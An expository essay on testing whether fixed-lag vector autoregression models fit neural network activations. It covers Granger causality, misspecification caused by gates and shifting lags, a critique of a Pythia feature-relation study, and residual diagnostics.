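# Testing whether a fixed-lag linear model fits neural network activations

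## What a fixed-lag linear model of activations assumes

A neural network that processes a sequence, such as a language model reading a text, computes new internal values, called activations, at every step. Researchers sometimes record a trained network's activations to see which parts tend to become active after which others. One tool for this is a linear model that predicts each recorded value from a weighted sum of all the values recorded over the last few steps. The researcher then draws the weights as a graph, with an arrow for each sizeable weight from one part of the network to another, and readers take the arrows to mean influence.

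Economists and neuroscientists have long used this model under the name vector autoregression (VAR). It uses a fixed number of past steps, and its weights are the same at every step and in every text. A neural network may not behave this way. If one part of the network influences another only for some inputs, the fitted graph can omit the connection, show a false one elsewhere, or average a positive and a negative effect to nearly zero. Statistical tests can expose many of these failures before anyone publishes the graph. Each test checks a particular assumption of the model, so it helps to list the assumptions.

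### Activation series

An activation series is a network's activations in order, one vector per step. Each coordinate of the vector is a unit, which can be a neuron or a feature that a researcher extracted afterwards. Much recent work on language models takes its features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions out of thousands. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept.

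At each step $t$, a recurrent network computes its hidden state $h_t = f(u_t, h_{t-1})$ from the input $u_t$ and the previous state $h_{t-1}$. The sequence of these states is the activation series, so the series is part of the network's computation.

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has no such state. Each of its layers computes a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one). To get a series, the researcher picks a layer and reads its vectors in token order, as *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does. The index $t$ then counts positions in a text. This series has the same format as one from a recurrent network, but the resemblance is misleading when interpreting how one vector influences another.

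### The model and its fit

Let $x_t$ be the vector of $n$ units at step $t$. The fixed-lag linear model with $p$ lags is

$$x_t = c + A_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + A_p x_{t-p} + e_t .$$

Here $c$ is a vector of constants, each $A_k$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of coefficients, and $e_t$ is the residual, the observed activation minus the model's one-step prediction. The entry $A_k(i,j)$ is the weight of unit $j$'s activation $k$ steps earlier in the prediction of unit $i$. The influence graph has an edge from $j$ to $i$ when $A_k(i,j)$ is nonzero for at least one lag $k$. Estimated coefficients are not exactly zero, so the researcher applies a significance test, a threshold or a penalty that removes small coefficients.

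If the researcher also has the network's inputs, they can enter the equation as further predictors:

$$x_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{p} A_k x_{t-k} + \sum_{k=0}^{q} D_k u_{t-k} + e_t .$$

Statisticians call this a VARX model, where the X stands for exogenous. *VARX Granger Analysis* (2024) covers influence in such models. The matrices $D_k$ capture the inputs' direct effects, and the matrices $A_k$ capture what the units' own past adds.

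Least squares chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. It can treat each unit separately. Collect the constant and all lagged values in one vector $w_t = (1, x_{t-1}, \dots, x_{t-p})$. The coefficients for unit $i$ are then

$$\hat\beta_i = \Big(\sum_t w_t w_t^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_t w_t\, x_{t,i},$$

provided that the matrix has an inverse. Each unit has $np+1$ coefficients and the whole model has about $pn^2$, which grows quickly. For thousands of units researchers usually add a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients (the lasso), which sets many of them to exactly zero.

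### Granger's comparison

The economist Clive Granger gave the graph its usual justification in 1969. Unit $j$ has a Granger influence on unit $i$ if the best prediction of $i$ from the past of all units has a smaller error variance than the best prediction from the same past with unit $j$ left out. A standard measure of strength is the logarithm of the ratio,

$$F_{j \to i} = \ln \frac{\text{error variance without the past of } j}{\text{error variance with the past of } j}.$$

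If leaving out $j$ raises the variance from 0.8 to 1.0, then $F = \ln 1.25 \approx 0.22$. If $j$ adds nothing, $F = 0$.

Whether one unit appears to influence another depends on which other units the model includes. *Granger Causality*, by Ding, Chen and Bressler, describes two cases where comparing only two series is misleading. In the first, $Y$ acts on $Z$ and $Z$ acts on $X$. The pairwise comparison shows a direct influence of $Y$ on $X$, which disappears once both predictions include the past of $Z$. In the second, one process drives two others with different delays, and the pairwise comparison shows an influence from the one that receives the signal earlier to the one that receives it later. A model fitted to all the recorded series together avoids both errors, but only if the intermediate or driving series is among them.

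In a correctly specified VAR, $j$ has a Granger influence on $i$ exactly when some $A_k(i,j)$ is nonzero (Elvira, 2026, *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*). This equivalence can fail when the VAR is misspecified, because Granger's definition refers to the best predictor of any form, while the coefficients belong to the best linear predictor.

### The assumptions one by one

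The first assumption is linearity. Doubling a unit's past value must double its contribution to the prediction, and that contribution must not depend on any other unit's value. A gate violates this independence because it multiplies one unit's effect by a value computed elsewhere in the network. In *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018) warn that linear models of nonlinear dynamics may give inconsistent estimates of Granger influence, so errors in the estimated graph may not disappear with more data. They add that a model with a separate curve for each predictor can still miss interactions between predictors.

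The coefficients must also be constant. The matrices $A_k$ have no time index, so the same weights must apply at every token position and in every kind of text. *Priors in Time* (2025) finds that the statistics of language model activations change along the sequence, which casts doubt on this assumption but does not refute it.

The model must also include enough lags. When the relevant past reaches further back than $p$ steps, the omitted terms bias the remaining coefficients. Elvira describes how a short-lag coefficient can absorb an effect that belongs to a longer lag, and how an influence spread thinly over many lags can become too weak to detect. Measurement noise, filtering, and recording only some of the components each generally turn an exact VAR into a process that needs infinitely many lags. In one of Elvira's simulations, the true system had five components and nine nonzero transition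 weights, and was observed with added noise. A three-lag least-squares fit to 200,000 samples produced 50 directed coefficients, and a lasso fit still kept 25. A researcher who records only some of a network's units should expect similar problems.

The fourth assumption, called causal sufficiency, is that no common driver is missing from the data. Elvira's example is breathing, which drives both heart rate and blood pressure. An analyst who records only those two may find an edge between them although neither acts on the other. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) calls causal sufficiency the "critical bridge" from a statement about prediction to one about mechanism. In a neural network, the obvious candidate for a missing driver is the input. Every unit responds to it, some sooner than others, and successive inputs are rarely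 independent.

Last, the residuals must be unpredictable. In the weakest sense, this means that each residual is uncorrelated with earlier residuals. A stronger requirement is that nothing in the past, combined in any way, helps predict the residual's average value, which makes the linear prediction the best possible one. The strongest is full independence from the past, which also rules out residuals whose spread is predictable. There is some reason to doubt that a neural network's residuals are unpredictable, because a trained network's inputs usually determine its activations, with no added noise. So $e_t$ contains whatever the newest input contributes, plus everything that the linear form fails to capture, and the second part has no particular reason to look random.

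### Why a successful fit proves nothing

Least squares returns an answer whether or not these assumptions hold. If a target $Y$ and predictors $X$ have finite variances, and no predictor is a linear combination of the others, exactly one linear function of $X$ has the smallest mean squared error. This function is the best linear predictor. *Inference for Projection Parameters in Linear Regression* (2023) compares it with the conditional expectation $E[Y \mid X]$, which is the best predictor among all functions and need not be linear. Under mild conditions, least squares converges to the best linear predictor whatever the form of the conditional expectation. *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification* (2014) points out that an analyst can therefore apparently always claim a linear relationship, which leaves the meaning of the coefficients unclear.

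The least-squares slope still has a meaning when the true relationship is not linear. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that, with a single predictor, it is the average of the slopes between all pairs of data points, weighted by the squared horizontal distance between the two points. This average is a valid summary of the data, but it can hide a nonlinear dependence. Suppose unit $i$ at each step equals the square of unit $j$ one step earlier, and $j$ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and at random. The slope is −1 from −1 to 0, +1 from 0 to 1, and 0 from −1 to 1, so the weighted average is zero. Least squares therefore finds no edge from $j$ to $i$, although the past of $j$ determines $i$ completely.

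A quick look at the fit won't reveal the problem either. The formula for $\hat\beta_i$ forces the residuals to be uncorrelated with every lagged unit in the equation, so those correlations will be zero however wrong the model is. A high share of explained variance is also weak evidence, because slow-moving units are easy to predict from their own past, and some language model features seem to move slowly. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added feature activations from earlier tokens to the reconstruction of a later hidden state, with activations from shuffled documents as a control. In its example with a one-token lag, the fitted weights were mostly positive, so the earlier features continued to contribute along their own directions. A model can explain much of the variance through this kind of persistence and still get every edge between different units wrong.

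### The main case: Song and colleagues on Pythia

The fullest application of a fixed-lag linear model to a language model comes from Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*. They recorded activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, on 50 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of texts. They did not take features from an existing autoencoder and then fit a VAR. They trained the features and the lagged coefficients together, with the model

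$$z_t = M z_t + \sum_{\tau=1}^{20} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + \epsilon_t ,$$

where $z_t$ holds the features at token $t$ (3,072 of them in the main examples) and $M$ describes relations between features at the same token.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that any VAR with a same-step term, such as $M z_t$, has an equivalent plain form. Moving $M z_t$ to the left gives $A_\tau = (I - M)^{-1} B_\tau$ and a residual $(I-M)^{-1}\epsilon_t$. The inverse exists because Song and colleagues require the same-token graph to have no cycles. The assumptions above therefore still apply, but the two forms can have different graphs. For example, if $j$ feeds $k$ with a lag and $k$ feeds $i$ at the same token, the plain form has an edge from $j$ to $i$ that the $B_\tau$ lack.

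A model with twenty lags and 3,072 features has about 189 million lagged coefficients. To interpret them, Song and colleagues took the maximum over the twenty lags for each pair of features. The largest coefficient in their list of representative lagged relations, 0.99, runs from a feature for official vocabulary ("senate", "state", "military") to one for verbs of official usage ("deny", "order", "sign"). Another, 0.81, runs from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them. A third, 0.74, runs from the official vocabulary to a group of adjectives such as "fast" and "continuous". The same-token coefficients in the list are smaller, ranging from 0.02 to 0.23.

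The maximum keeps any link that appears at any lag, as intended, but it discards which lag that was. Song and colleagues report that many of the twenty lags contribute to the nationality relation, and they infer that such relations occur over "a broad and uncertain time span". This is hard to reconcile with a model whose lags have fixed weights. In a preliminary run with up to 100 lags, they recovered more relations, including "seek" to "opportunity", so twenty lags evidently missed some.

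Their quantitative test of the relations used text with a known pattern. Legal documents in the Pile often begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED", and emails and XML files have similar regularities. For each type of text, they picked the feature pair that matched the pattern and divided its coefficient by the standard deviation of all coefficients in the matrix. They call the result a relation recovery score. The baseline was an ordinary regression of standard sparse autoencoder features on their own past.

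| Relation recovery score | Legal | XML | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues' model | 19.95 | 8.63 | 2.66 |
| Autoencoder plus regression | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

(An appendix gives 20.02 against 2.39 for what appears to be the legal comparison, without explaining why the baseline is more than four times higher there.)

The gap is large, but the score measures how far one coefficient stands out from the others, not how well the model predicts. A penalty on coefficient size shrinks most coefficients toward zero, which reduces the standard deviation in the score's denominator. Song and colleagues use such a penalty and mention none for the baseline, so part of the gap may come from the penalty alone. A high score is also possible when the relation holds only in legal text.

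The paper reports several other checks. On synthetic data with up to 1,024 dimensions the method recovered the hidden variables with a correlation of about 0.9, but Song and colleagues generated those data from the linear model itself, so the result shows that the estimator works when the assumptions are true. On real activations they report:

- reconstruction loss, which measures how well the features at a token rebuild the activation at that same token and involves no lags;
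- an "independence loss", which despite its name is the average absolute size of the residual;
- the sparsity of the coefficient matrices;
- scores on SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which by their own account does not reflect relations between features.

An appendix lists the same four benchmark scores as the main text, but labels them as results from a variant for another language model, Gemma-2-2B. That variant has only the same-token matrix, so if the label is right, the scores do not come from a lagged model.

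Of these, only the independence loss bears on the lagged prediction. It fell from 4.38 to 0.14 when Song and colleagues raised its weight in training from 0 to 0.1, in a run with five lags. But the encoder trains together with the coefficients, and the loss function as printed does not fix the scale of the features, so the residual can shrink because the lags predict better or because the features get smaller. Without the variance of the features, a reader can't tell these apart. The paper doesn't report one-step prediction error on held-out text, the share of variance explained by the lags, the autocorrelation of the residuals, or a test for nonlinearity. The fitted model's assumptions may hold on real activations, but the paper doesn't test them.

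Song and colleagues acknowledge that activation functions and attention make the network nonlinear. They defend a linear model because many successful interpretability methods rest on linear approximations, linear models are easier for people to understand, and earlier work found that linear approximations capture much of the variance in activations "within specific contexts". They also give a practical reason. In their scaling experiment, one nonlinear alternative ran out of memory above 200 dimensions and another could not go beyond 16, while language models need thousands.

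The practical argument is a good reason to start with a linear model, but it isn't evidence that the model fits. The success of linear methods elsewhere mostly concerns how a network encodes a concept at one token, and a network can encode every concept linearly even if its features change in a highly nonlinear way from one token to the next. The variance captured within specific contexts is evidence for a separate linear model in each context, whereas the published graph comes from one set of coefficients for the whole Pile.

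### Predictive and mechanistic influence

Even a model that passed every test would not settle whether its edges show predictive or mechanistic influence. Influence is predictive if the past of $j$ helps to forecast $i$, and mechanistic if changing $j$ directly, with the input left alone, would later change $i$. Neuroscientists have argued over the same distinction. *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2017) defends Granger analysis as a measure of directed functional connectivity, meaning dependence among observed signals, and reserves the term effective connectivity for claims about the circuit that produced them. It also lists linearity, stationarity (statistical properties that stay the same over time) and outside inputs among the method's remaining challenges.

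For a recurrent network the two senses can coincide. The state at $t-1$ feeds the state at $t$, and the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$, measures how strongly. A lag-1 coefficient can approximate one of these derivatives. But given the complete state and the current input, $h_{t-2}$ affects $h_t$ only through $h_{t-1}$. So if a researcher has recorded every state variable and included the inputs, a clearly nonzero coefficient at lag 2 is a sign that the model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of coefficients would make its form match the network.

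In a transformer reading a fixed text, by contrast, attention carries a vector at one layer to the next layer up, at the same token or a later one. Nothing carries it to the same layer at a later token or to a lower layer (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026, *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*). *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) likewise states that a standard transformer builds each representation only from past representations in lower layers. So the derivative of a layer's activation at token $t$ with respect to the same layer's activation at token $t-1$ is exactly zero. An edge between two units of the same layer, at any lag of one token or more, can therefore be predictive but never mechanistic.

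Such edges would appear even if no information passed between tokens. At the bottom of the network, each vector is just the stored embedding of the current word. A lagged model fitted to these vectors will still show that "New" helps to predict "York", because "York" often follows "New" in English. The result would be the same for a table of word vectors with no network attached.

The edges Song and colleagues report are of this same-layer kind. The link from "appeals" to "affirmed" may well be a real regularity of American court documents that Pythia has learned to represent. Song and colleagues call the link causal and write of "information flow pathways", but the architecture rules out this interpretation for text that the network processes without generating it.

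During generation, a change high in the network can affect the same layer and lower layers at later tokens, but only through the token the model produces, which becomes its next input. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that this channel carries at most about 17 bits per token with a vocabulary of 100,000. A change in an activation has no effect through this channel unless it changes which token is chosen, in which case it can change everything afterwards. Constant coefficients describe this behavior poorly. A researcher who wants lagged edges that could correspond to a mechanism in a transformer has to take the source from a lower layer than the target, where attention provides a path.

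## How gates and shifting lags distort the influence graph

A fixed-lag linear model has one fixed weight for each pair of units and each lag. In most sequence networks these weights aren't fixed, because at some step the network multiplies one computed value by another. The first value, called a gate, controls how much of the second gets through. Recurrent networks, state-space layers and attention all contain gates in some form, and their equations show what the weights depend on.

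### Where the changing weights come from

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is the classic gated recurrent network. Each of its units has a memory cell $C_t$ and an output $h_t$, which follow

$$C_t = f_t \circ C_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde C_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(C_t),$$

where $\circ$ means multiplication unit by unit. The candidate $\tilde C_t$ is new information that the cell could store. The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ all lie between 0 and 1. Each gate is a weighted sum of the current input and the previous outputs, passed through the logistic function $\sigma$. For the forget gate,

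$$f_t = \sigma(W_f u_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f).$$

With the gates held fixed, a change in $C_{t-1}$ carries over to $C_t$ with weight $f_t$. This weight is near 1 when the cell keeps its content and near 0 when the cell erases it, and it depends partly on other units through the matrix $U_f$. The same applies to the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler design that uses a single gate to set the proportions of old and new content.

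A state-space layer updates a hidden state $s_t$ by $s_t = \bar A_t s_{t-1} + \bar B_t u_t$. If both matrices were constant, the effect of an input would depend only on its age, and a linear model with enough lags could match it. In selective state-space layers, of which Mamba is the best known, the network computes the matrices from the current input. An input from $k$ steps ago then enters the state with the weight

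$$\bar A_t\, \bar A_{t-1} \cdots \bar A_{t-k+1}\, \bar B_{t-k},$$

so every token in between can weaken it. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, calls this a linear VAR with time-varying coefficients. It is linear only once the matrices are given, because the inputs also determine the matrices, and doubling an input need not double its effect. Bai adds that Qwen3-Next, a production-scale language model, alternates layers of this kind with attention, so gated recurrence is not confined to older networks.

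An attention head computes its output at token $t$ from the vectors $v$ that the layer below holds for this token and all earlier ones:

$$o_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} a_{t,k}\, M v_{t-k}, \qquad a_{t,k} = \frac{\exp(v_t^\top J\, v_{t-k})}{\sum_{l=0}^{t-1} \exp(v_t^\top J\, v_{t-l})}.$$

$M$ and $J$ are learned matrices. The first equation has the form of an autoregression from the lower layer to the higher one, with coefficient matrix $a_{t,k}M$ at lag $k$. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) also describes a head as an autoregressive model whose coefficients adapt to the data. Bai writes the transformer as a nonlinear, time-varying VAR and contrasts it with the classical VAR, whose coefficient matrices are fixed. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) puts the order of the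 autoregression, the number of past tokens it uses, at about 100,000 for a typical language model. A model with fixed coefficients and twenty lags therefore uses far fewer past tokens than a typical language model does.

The weights $a_{t,k}$ are positive and sum to one, so a single head uses positive multiples of the same matrix $M$ at every lag. Duthé and colleagues show the consequence by having a head predict the position of a mass on a spring from its last two positions. For a stiff spring, the correct coefficients are −0.44 and −0.98, and the head reproduced the motion because one negative output weight can make both coefficients negative. A softer spring needs one positive and one negative coefficient. A single head failed in that case, but two heads with output weights of opposite sign succeeded. Two such heads could therefore also reverse the sign of an influence over time, if each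 dominated at different times.

In fact, one head can be enough to reverse an influence. A change in an earlier vector $v_{t-k}$ also changes its score, and with it the share of attention that every other token receives. For small changes the total effect on the output is

$$d o_t = a_{t,k}\Big[\, M\, dv_{t-k} + (M v_{t-k} - o_t)\,(v_t^\top J\, dv_{t-k}) \Big].$$

The second term can have either sign, so the attention weight times $M$ is only part of the influence. Computing the full influence requires the Jacobian.

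How much the weights vary depends on the task. Duthé and colleagues also trained a transformer on two masses joined by springs. When it received both positions at three successive times, its attention pattern stayed fairly stable, so a fixed-lag model might fit that case well. When it received only one of the two positions, its attention jumped rapidly between the three lags. Adding a fourth time step made the pattern more structured again.

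Attention weights can also change with position in the text. A head that attends evenly to all available tokens gives each a weight of $1/t$, which is 0.5 at the second token and 0.01 at the hundredth. *Priors in Time* reports that the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of concepts needed to describe them, rises steadily with position in two pretrained language models. Coefficients that change with position could produce this rise, but so could a model with constant coefficients during its first steps, while it is still accumulating inputs.

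### A worked example with one gate

The smallest case has a source unit $x$, a gate $g$ and a target unit $y$:

$$y_t = g_{t-1}\, x_{t-1} + e_t .$$

The source $x_t$ and the noise $e_t$ are independent standard normal variables, redrawn at each step, and the gate $g$ is independent of both. Suppose first that $g$ is 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, so the true weight of $x$ on $y$ is either 0 or 1.

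A pooled fit uses all steps together. Since $x$ has mean zero and variance one, the least-squares slope of $y_t$ on $x_{t-1}$ is

$$E[x_{t-1} y_t] = E[g_{t-1}]\,E[x_{t-1}^2] = 0.5 .$$

The pooled coefficient of 0.5 is wrong in both states of the gate. The prediction error is $(g_{t-1} - 0.5)\,x_{t-1} + e_t$, with variance $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. A model fitted separately to each gate state would have an error variance of 1. The pooled fit still finds the edge but understates its strength by Granger's measure. Leaving out $x$ raises the error variance from 1.25 to 1.5, which gives $F = \ln 1.2 \approx 0.18$. With the gate open, leaving out $x$ would raise the variance from 1 to 2, which gives $F = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

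Suppose the gate instead reverses the sign, with $g$ equal to +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The slope is then $E[g] = 0$ and the error variance is 2, the same as if $x were left out of the model. The graph therefore has no edge from $x$ to $y$, although $x$ acts on $y$ at full strength at every step.

The effects cancel completely only because the two signs are equally common. If $g$ is +1 with probability $q$ and −1 otherwise, the slope is $2q - 1$. At $q = 0.9$ the slope is 0.8, so the graph shows a somewhat weaker edge but not that its sign reverses one time in ten. In real networks, partly cancelled edges like this are probably more common than edges that vanish entirely.

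The researcher might hope to see the gate itself in the graph. But its covariance with the target is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g_{t-1}, y_t) = E[x_{t-1}]\,\mathrm{Var}(g_{t-1}) = 0,$$

because $x$ has mean zero. So the gate gets no edge, even when it is among the recorded units. If $x$ had mean $\mu$ instead, the gate would get a slope of $\mu$. This matters for sparse autoencoders whose features cannot go below zero, since their means are positive. A gate acting on such a feature can show up in the graph, but as a unit that adds a fixed amount to the target. Nothing in the graph reveals that it controls another edge.

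Given enough data, these results hold whether the gate switches at every step or stays in one state for a thousand steps, but they require the gate to be independent of the source. Suppose the gate opens only when $|x| > 1$. It is then open 32% of the time, but the pooled slope is 0.80, because least squares gives the most weight to large values of $x$, and those are the values that pass through the gate. Attention is more like this dependent gate, since each attention weight depends on the vector it multiplies. A pooled coefficient fitted to a head's output therefore does not generally equal the head's average attention weight times $M$.

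### A false edge to a bystander

Next, add a fourth unit that receives the same gated signal as $y$, one step sooner:

$$z_t = g_t\, x_t + \eta_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is independent standard normal noise. The unit $z$ is a bystander, in that changing it would do nothing to $y$.

In the sign-flip case, $z$ is uncorrelated with $x$, so we can compute their least-squares slopes separately. The variance of $z$ is 2, and its covariance with the next value of $y$ is $E[g^2 x^2] = 1$. The slopes are therefore $1/2$ for $z$ and 0 for $x$. Every other coefficient in the equation for $y$, including those on its own past, is zero. The only edge into $y$ in the finished graph therefore comes from $z$, which is the wrong unit.

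With the on/off gate the damage is milder. Here $x$ and $z$ have covariance 0.5, $z$ has variance 1.5, and each has covariance 0.5 with the next $y$. The slopes $\beta_x$ and $\beta_z$ solve

$$\beta_x + 0.5\,\beta_z = 0.5, \qquad 0.5\,\beta_x + 1.5\,\beta_z = 0.5,$$

which gives $\beta_x = 0.4$ and $\beta_z = 0.2$. The true source keeps the larger coefficient but loses part of it to the bystander.

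| Gate values | Bystander recorded | Slope of $x$ | Slope of $g$ | Slope of $z$ | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | no | 0.5 | 0 | – | 1.25 |
| 0 or 1 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.20 |
| +1 or −1 | no | 0 | 0 | – | 2.00 |
| +1 or −1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.50 |

Recording the missing common driver, the usual remedy for a false edge, doesn't help here because the table already assumes that the researcher has recorded both $x$ and $g$. The false edge remains because a weighted sum of $x$ and $g$ cannot express their product. If the researcher adds $g_{t-1}x_{t-1}$ as a predictor, its coefficient is 1 and the bystander's falls to zero. Without that product term, adding $z$ cuts the error variance from 2 to 1.5, so a researcher who selects units by how much they improve the prediction would keep the bystander and discard the source.

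Whether the edge from $z$ is false in Granger's sense depends on which other variables are recorded. If $x$ and $g$ are both recorded, the best predictor is their product and $z$ adds nothing. If instead the gate is hidden and changes at random at each step, the best predictor of $y_t$ is $x_{t-1}\tanh(x_{t-1}z_{t-1})$, in which $z$ helps to infer the gate's current sign. In this case $z$ has predictive influence on $y$ but still no mechanistic influence. The linear fit still misses the influence of $x$, which the best predictor needs as much as $z$.

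### One edge spread over many lags

A gate can also change when an influence arrives. Suppose that $y$ copies $x$ from a varying distance,

$$y_t = x_{t-L_t} + e_t,$$

where the lag $L_t$ is a whole number from 1 to 20, drawn afresh at each step with equal probabilities. An attention head that looks for a particular kind of word behaves somewhat like this, because the word can be at any distance. The pooled slope at lag $k$ is the probability that $L_t = k$, which is 0.05 for every lag.

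At every step, $y$ receives one past value of $x$ with weight 1, but the fit shows twenty weak effects. Together they explain 2.5% of the variance of $y$, whereas a model given the correct lag at each step would explain 50%. The edge in the graph depends on how the researcher combines the lags. Summing the coefficients gives 1, the correct total, but taking their maximum gives 0.05, so any threshold above that deletes the edge.

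A different process has the same coefficients. Let $y$ be the sum of the last twenty values of $x$, each with a constant weight of 0.05, plus noise of variance 1.95. The fixed-lag model is correct for this process. In both processes, $y$ has variance 2, covariance 0.05 with each of the last twenty values of $x$, and covariance $(20-h)/400$ with its own value $h$ steps earlier, for $h$ from 1 to 19. Least squares uses only means, variances and covariances, so the two processes cannot be distinguished by a fixed-lag fit, however much data there is.

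Song and colleagues found that the edge from nationality adjectives to nouns was spread across the twenty lags, and they read this as a sign of an uncertain time span. In an appendix, they suggest that even a single relation may need a different number of steps in different contexts, which would make its lag shift. If they are right, the twenty coefficients are averages over contexts, and the fixed-lag model is misspecified for this edge, one of its leading examples.

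A shifting lag seems the more natural reading, since an adjective usually stands close to its noun but not always right next to it, but the coefficients alone don't prove it. A nationality feature might instead have a small, constant association with nouns at every distance, because an article about Japan keeps mentioning Japanese things. The published value of 0.81 doesn't distinguish these explanations, because it is the largest of twenty coefficients between features whose scale the training loss does not fix. Song and colleagues could fit the model separately to texts with different adjective-noun distances and see whether the peak moves.

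### Two gates found in trained networks

Researchers have traced gates of this kind in real networks. The two best-described cases for this purpose are from 2019 and 2020 and involve recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced in language modelling.

The first is a circuit for grammatical agreement. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. To continue "the boys near the car" with "greet" and not "greets", the network has to retain the plural number of the subject while it processes a singular noun. They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb the higher probability. Two units had large effects, each for only one grammatical number. Zeroing unit 776 reduced accuracy on plural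 subjects followed by a singular noun from 92% to 48%, and zeroing unit 988 reduced accuracy on singular subjects followed by a plural noun from 87.2% to 54.2%.

Lakretz and colleagues then looked for what controls the gates of these two cells. Unit 1150 stays active from the subject to its verb, even when another verb comes between them, and its activity then drops sharply. Its weights onto the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights onto their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore biases both cells toward keeping their content and not storing new nouns. When its activity turns negative after the verb, it biases them toward updating.

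In the notation of the worked example, unit 1150 is $g$, the number of the current noun is $x$, and the number unit is $y$. The noun "boys" reaches the cell and "car" mostly does not, but a pooled fit would give both nouns the same weight. The lag also varies, because the verb comes one word after the subject in "the boy greets" and five words after it in "the boy near the car kindly greets".

The evidence for the number units, 776 and 988, is stronger than the evidence that unit 1150 helps control the gates. Lakretz and colleagues removed each unit in turn, including 1150, and only removing 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy on the harder sentences to about chance. Removing the syntax units together, including 1150, significantly reduced accuracy on four of five tasks with an intervening noun, and the reduction on the fifth was not quite significant ($p = 0.052$). They inferred 1150's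 role in operating the gates from its weights and activity, and they claim only partial control. A later paper, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), describes these units again, including a syntax unit that follows the main subject and its verb across different constructions.

The second case is close to a literal sign flip. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) trained networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. They began with an artificial language whose words had values from −2 to 2. One modifier doubled the value of the next word, and another reversed the sign of the next four. The trained network assigned +1 to "good", +2 to "extremely good" and −1 to "not good".

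Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then studied a GRU trained on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured how much reading it changes the input Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the next input. Most words changed it very little, but a few, including "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", changed it a lot. These words push the hidden state away from the line along which it accumulates sentiment, and the state drifts back over five to ten tokens. When they removed this displacement at every step, the network lost its sensitivity to modifiers but still added up positive and negative words, which is good evidence that the displacement is the gate.

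They also wrote the changing Jacobian as a constant matrix plus a few correction terms,

$$J(h) = J(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big[(h - h^*)^\top m^p\big] A^p ,$$

where $h^*$ is a state on the line, $h$ is the state just after a modifier, and the vectors $m^p$ and matrices $A^p$ come from a regression. One correction term captured 83% of the variation across modifiers, two captured 96%, and three captured 98%. The Jacobian multiplies the next word, so each correction is a product of the hidden state and the input. A linear model with inputs, the VARX of the previous section, has the constant matrix and lacks the products.

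Yet a model without the products can still predict well. On the Yelp reviews, a classifier with one fixed weight per word was 93.57% accurate, compared with 95.84% for the GRU. Letting modifier words change the weights of the words after them raised the simple classifier's accuracy to 95.40%. Fixed weights do well because most words in a review do not follow a modifier, so the linear model's accuracy alone would give a researcher little reason to suspect a gate.

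Gating also varies with the architecture. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained a recurrent network without gates on the same reviews, and putting "not" or "extremely" before "awesome" or "awful" barely changed the value it gave either word. Shuffling the words of each review reduced the gated networks' accuracy but had no comparable effect on this network's. One fixed weight per word may therefore be a nearly accurate description of it.

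## Correlation and changing variance left in the residuals

A fixed-lag model can predict well even when it averages over a gate, so evidence against it has to come from its errors. Let $r_t$ denote the vector of fitted residuals at step $t$, and $T$ the number of steps. If the model is right, nothing recorded before step $t$ should help predict $r_t$ or its spread.

### Plotting the residuals

The researcher plots one target's residuals against token position, then separately for each class of input (code, legal text, email), then against each lagged unit. If the average residual drifts with position, the constants or coefficients probably change along the text. If the residuals are larger in one class, the pooled fit may suit that class less well, or the class may be noisier.

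A plot of the residuals against a lagged unit should show a level band of constant width. A curve in the band means that the unit's effect is not linear. In the earlier example where unit $i$ is the square of unit $j$, the fitted slope is zero, but the plot clearly shows a curve. The residual is 1/3 after $j = \pm 1$ and −2/3 after $j = 0$.

The on/off gate produces a different shape, a bow tie. Its residual is $r_t = (g_{t-1} - 0.5)\,x_{t-1} + e_t$, so the points scatter around a line of slope +0.5 when the gate is open and −0.5 when it is closed. The residuals have a standard deviation of 1 at $x_{t-1} = 0$ and 1.41 at $x_{t-1} = \pm 2$. The other plots, even one sorted by gate state, show nothing unusual because the residuals have mean zero and variance 1.25 in both states.

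Nobody can look at every plot for a large model. Song and colleagues' model would need 189 million, and plotting only the edges in the graph would miss the ones that cancelled, so the rest of the work requires test statistics.

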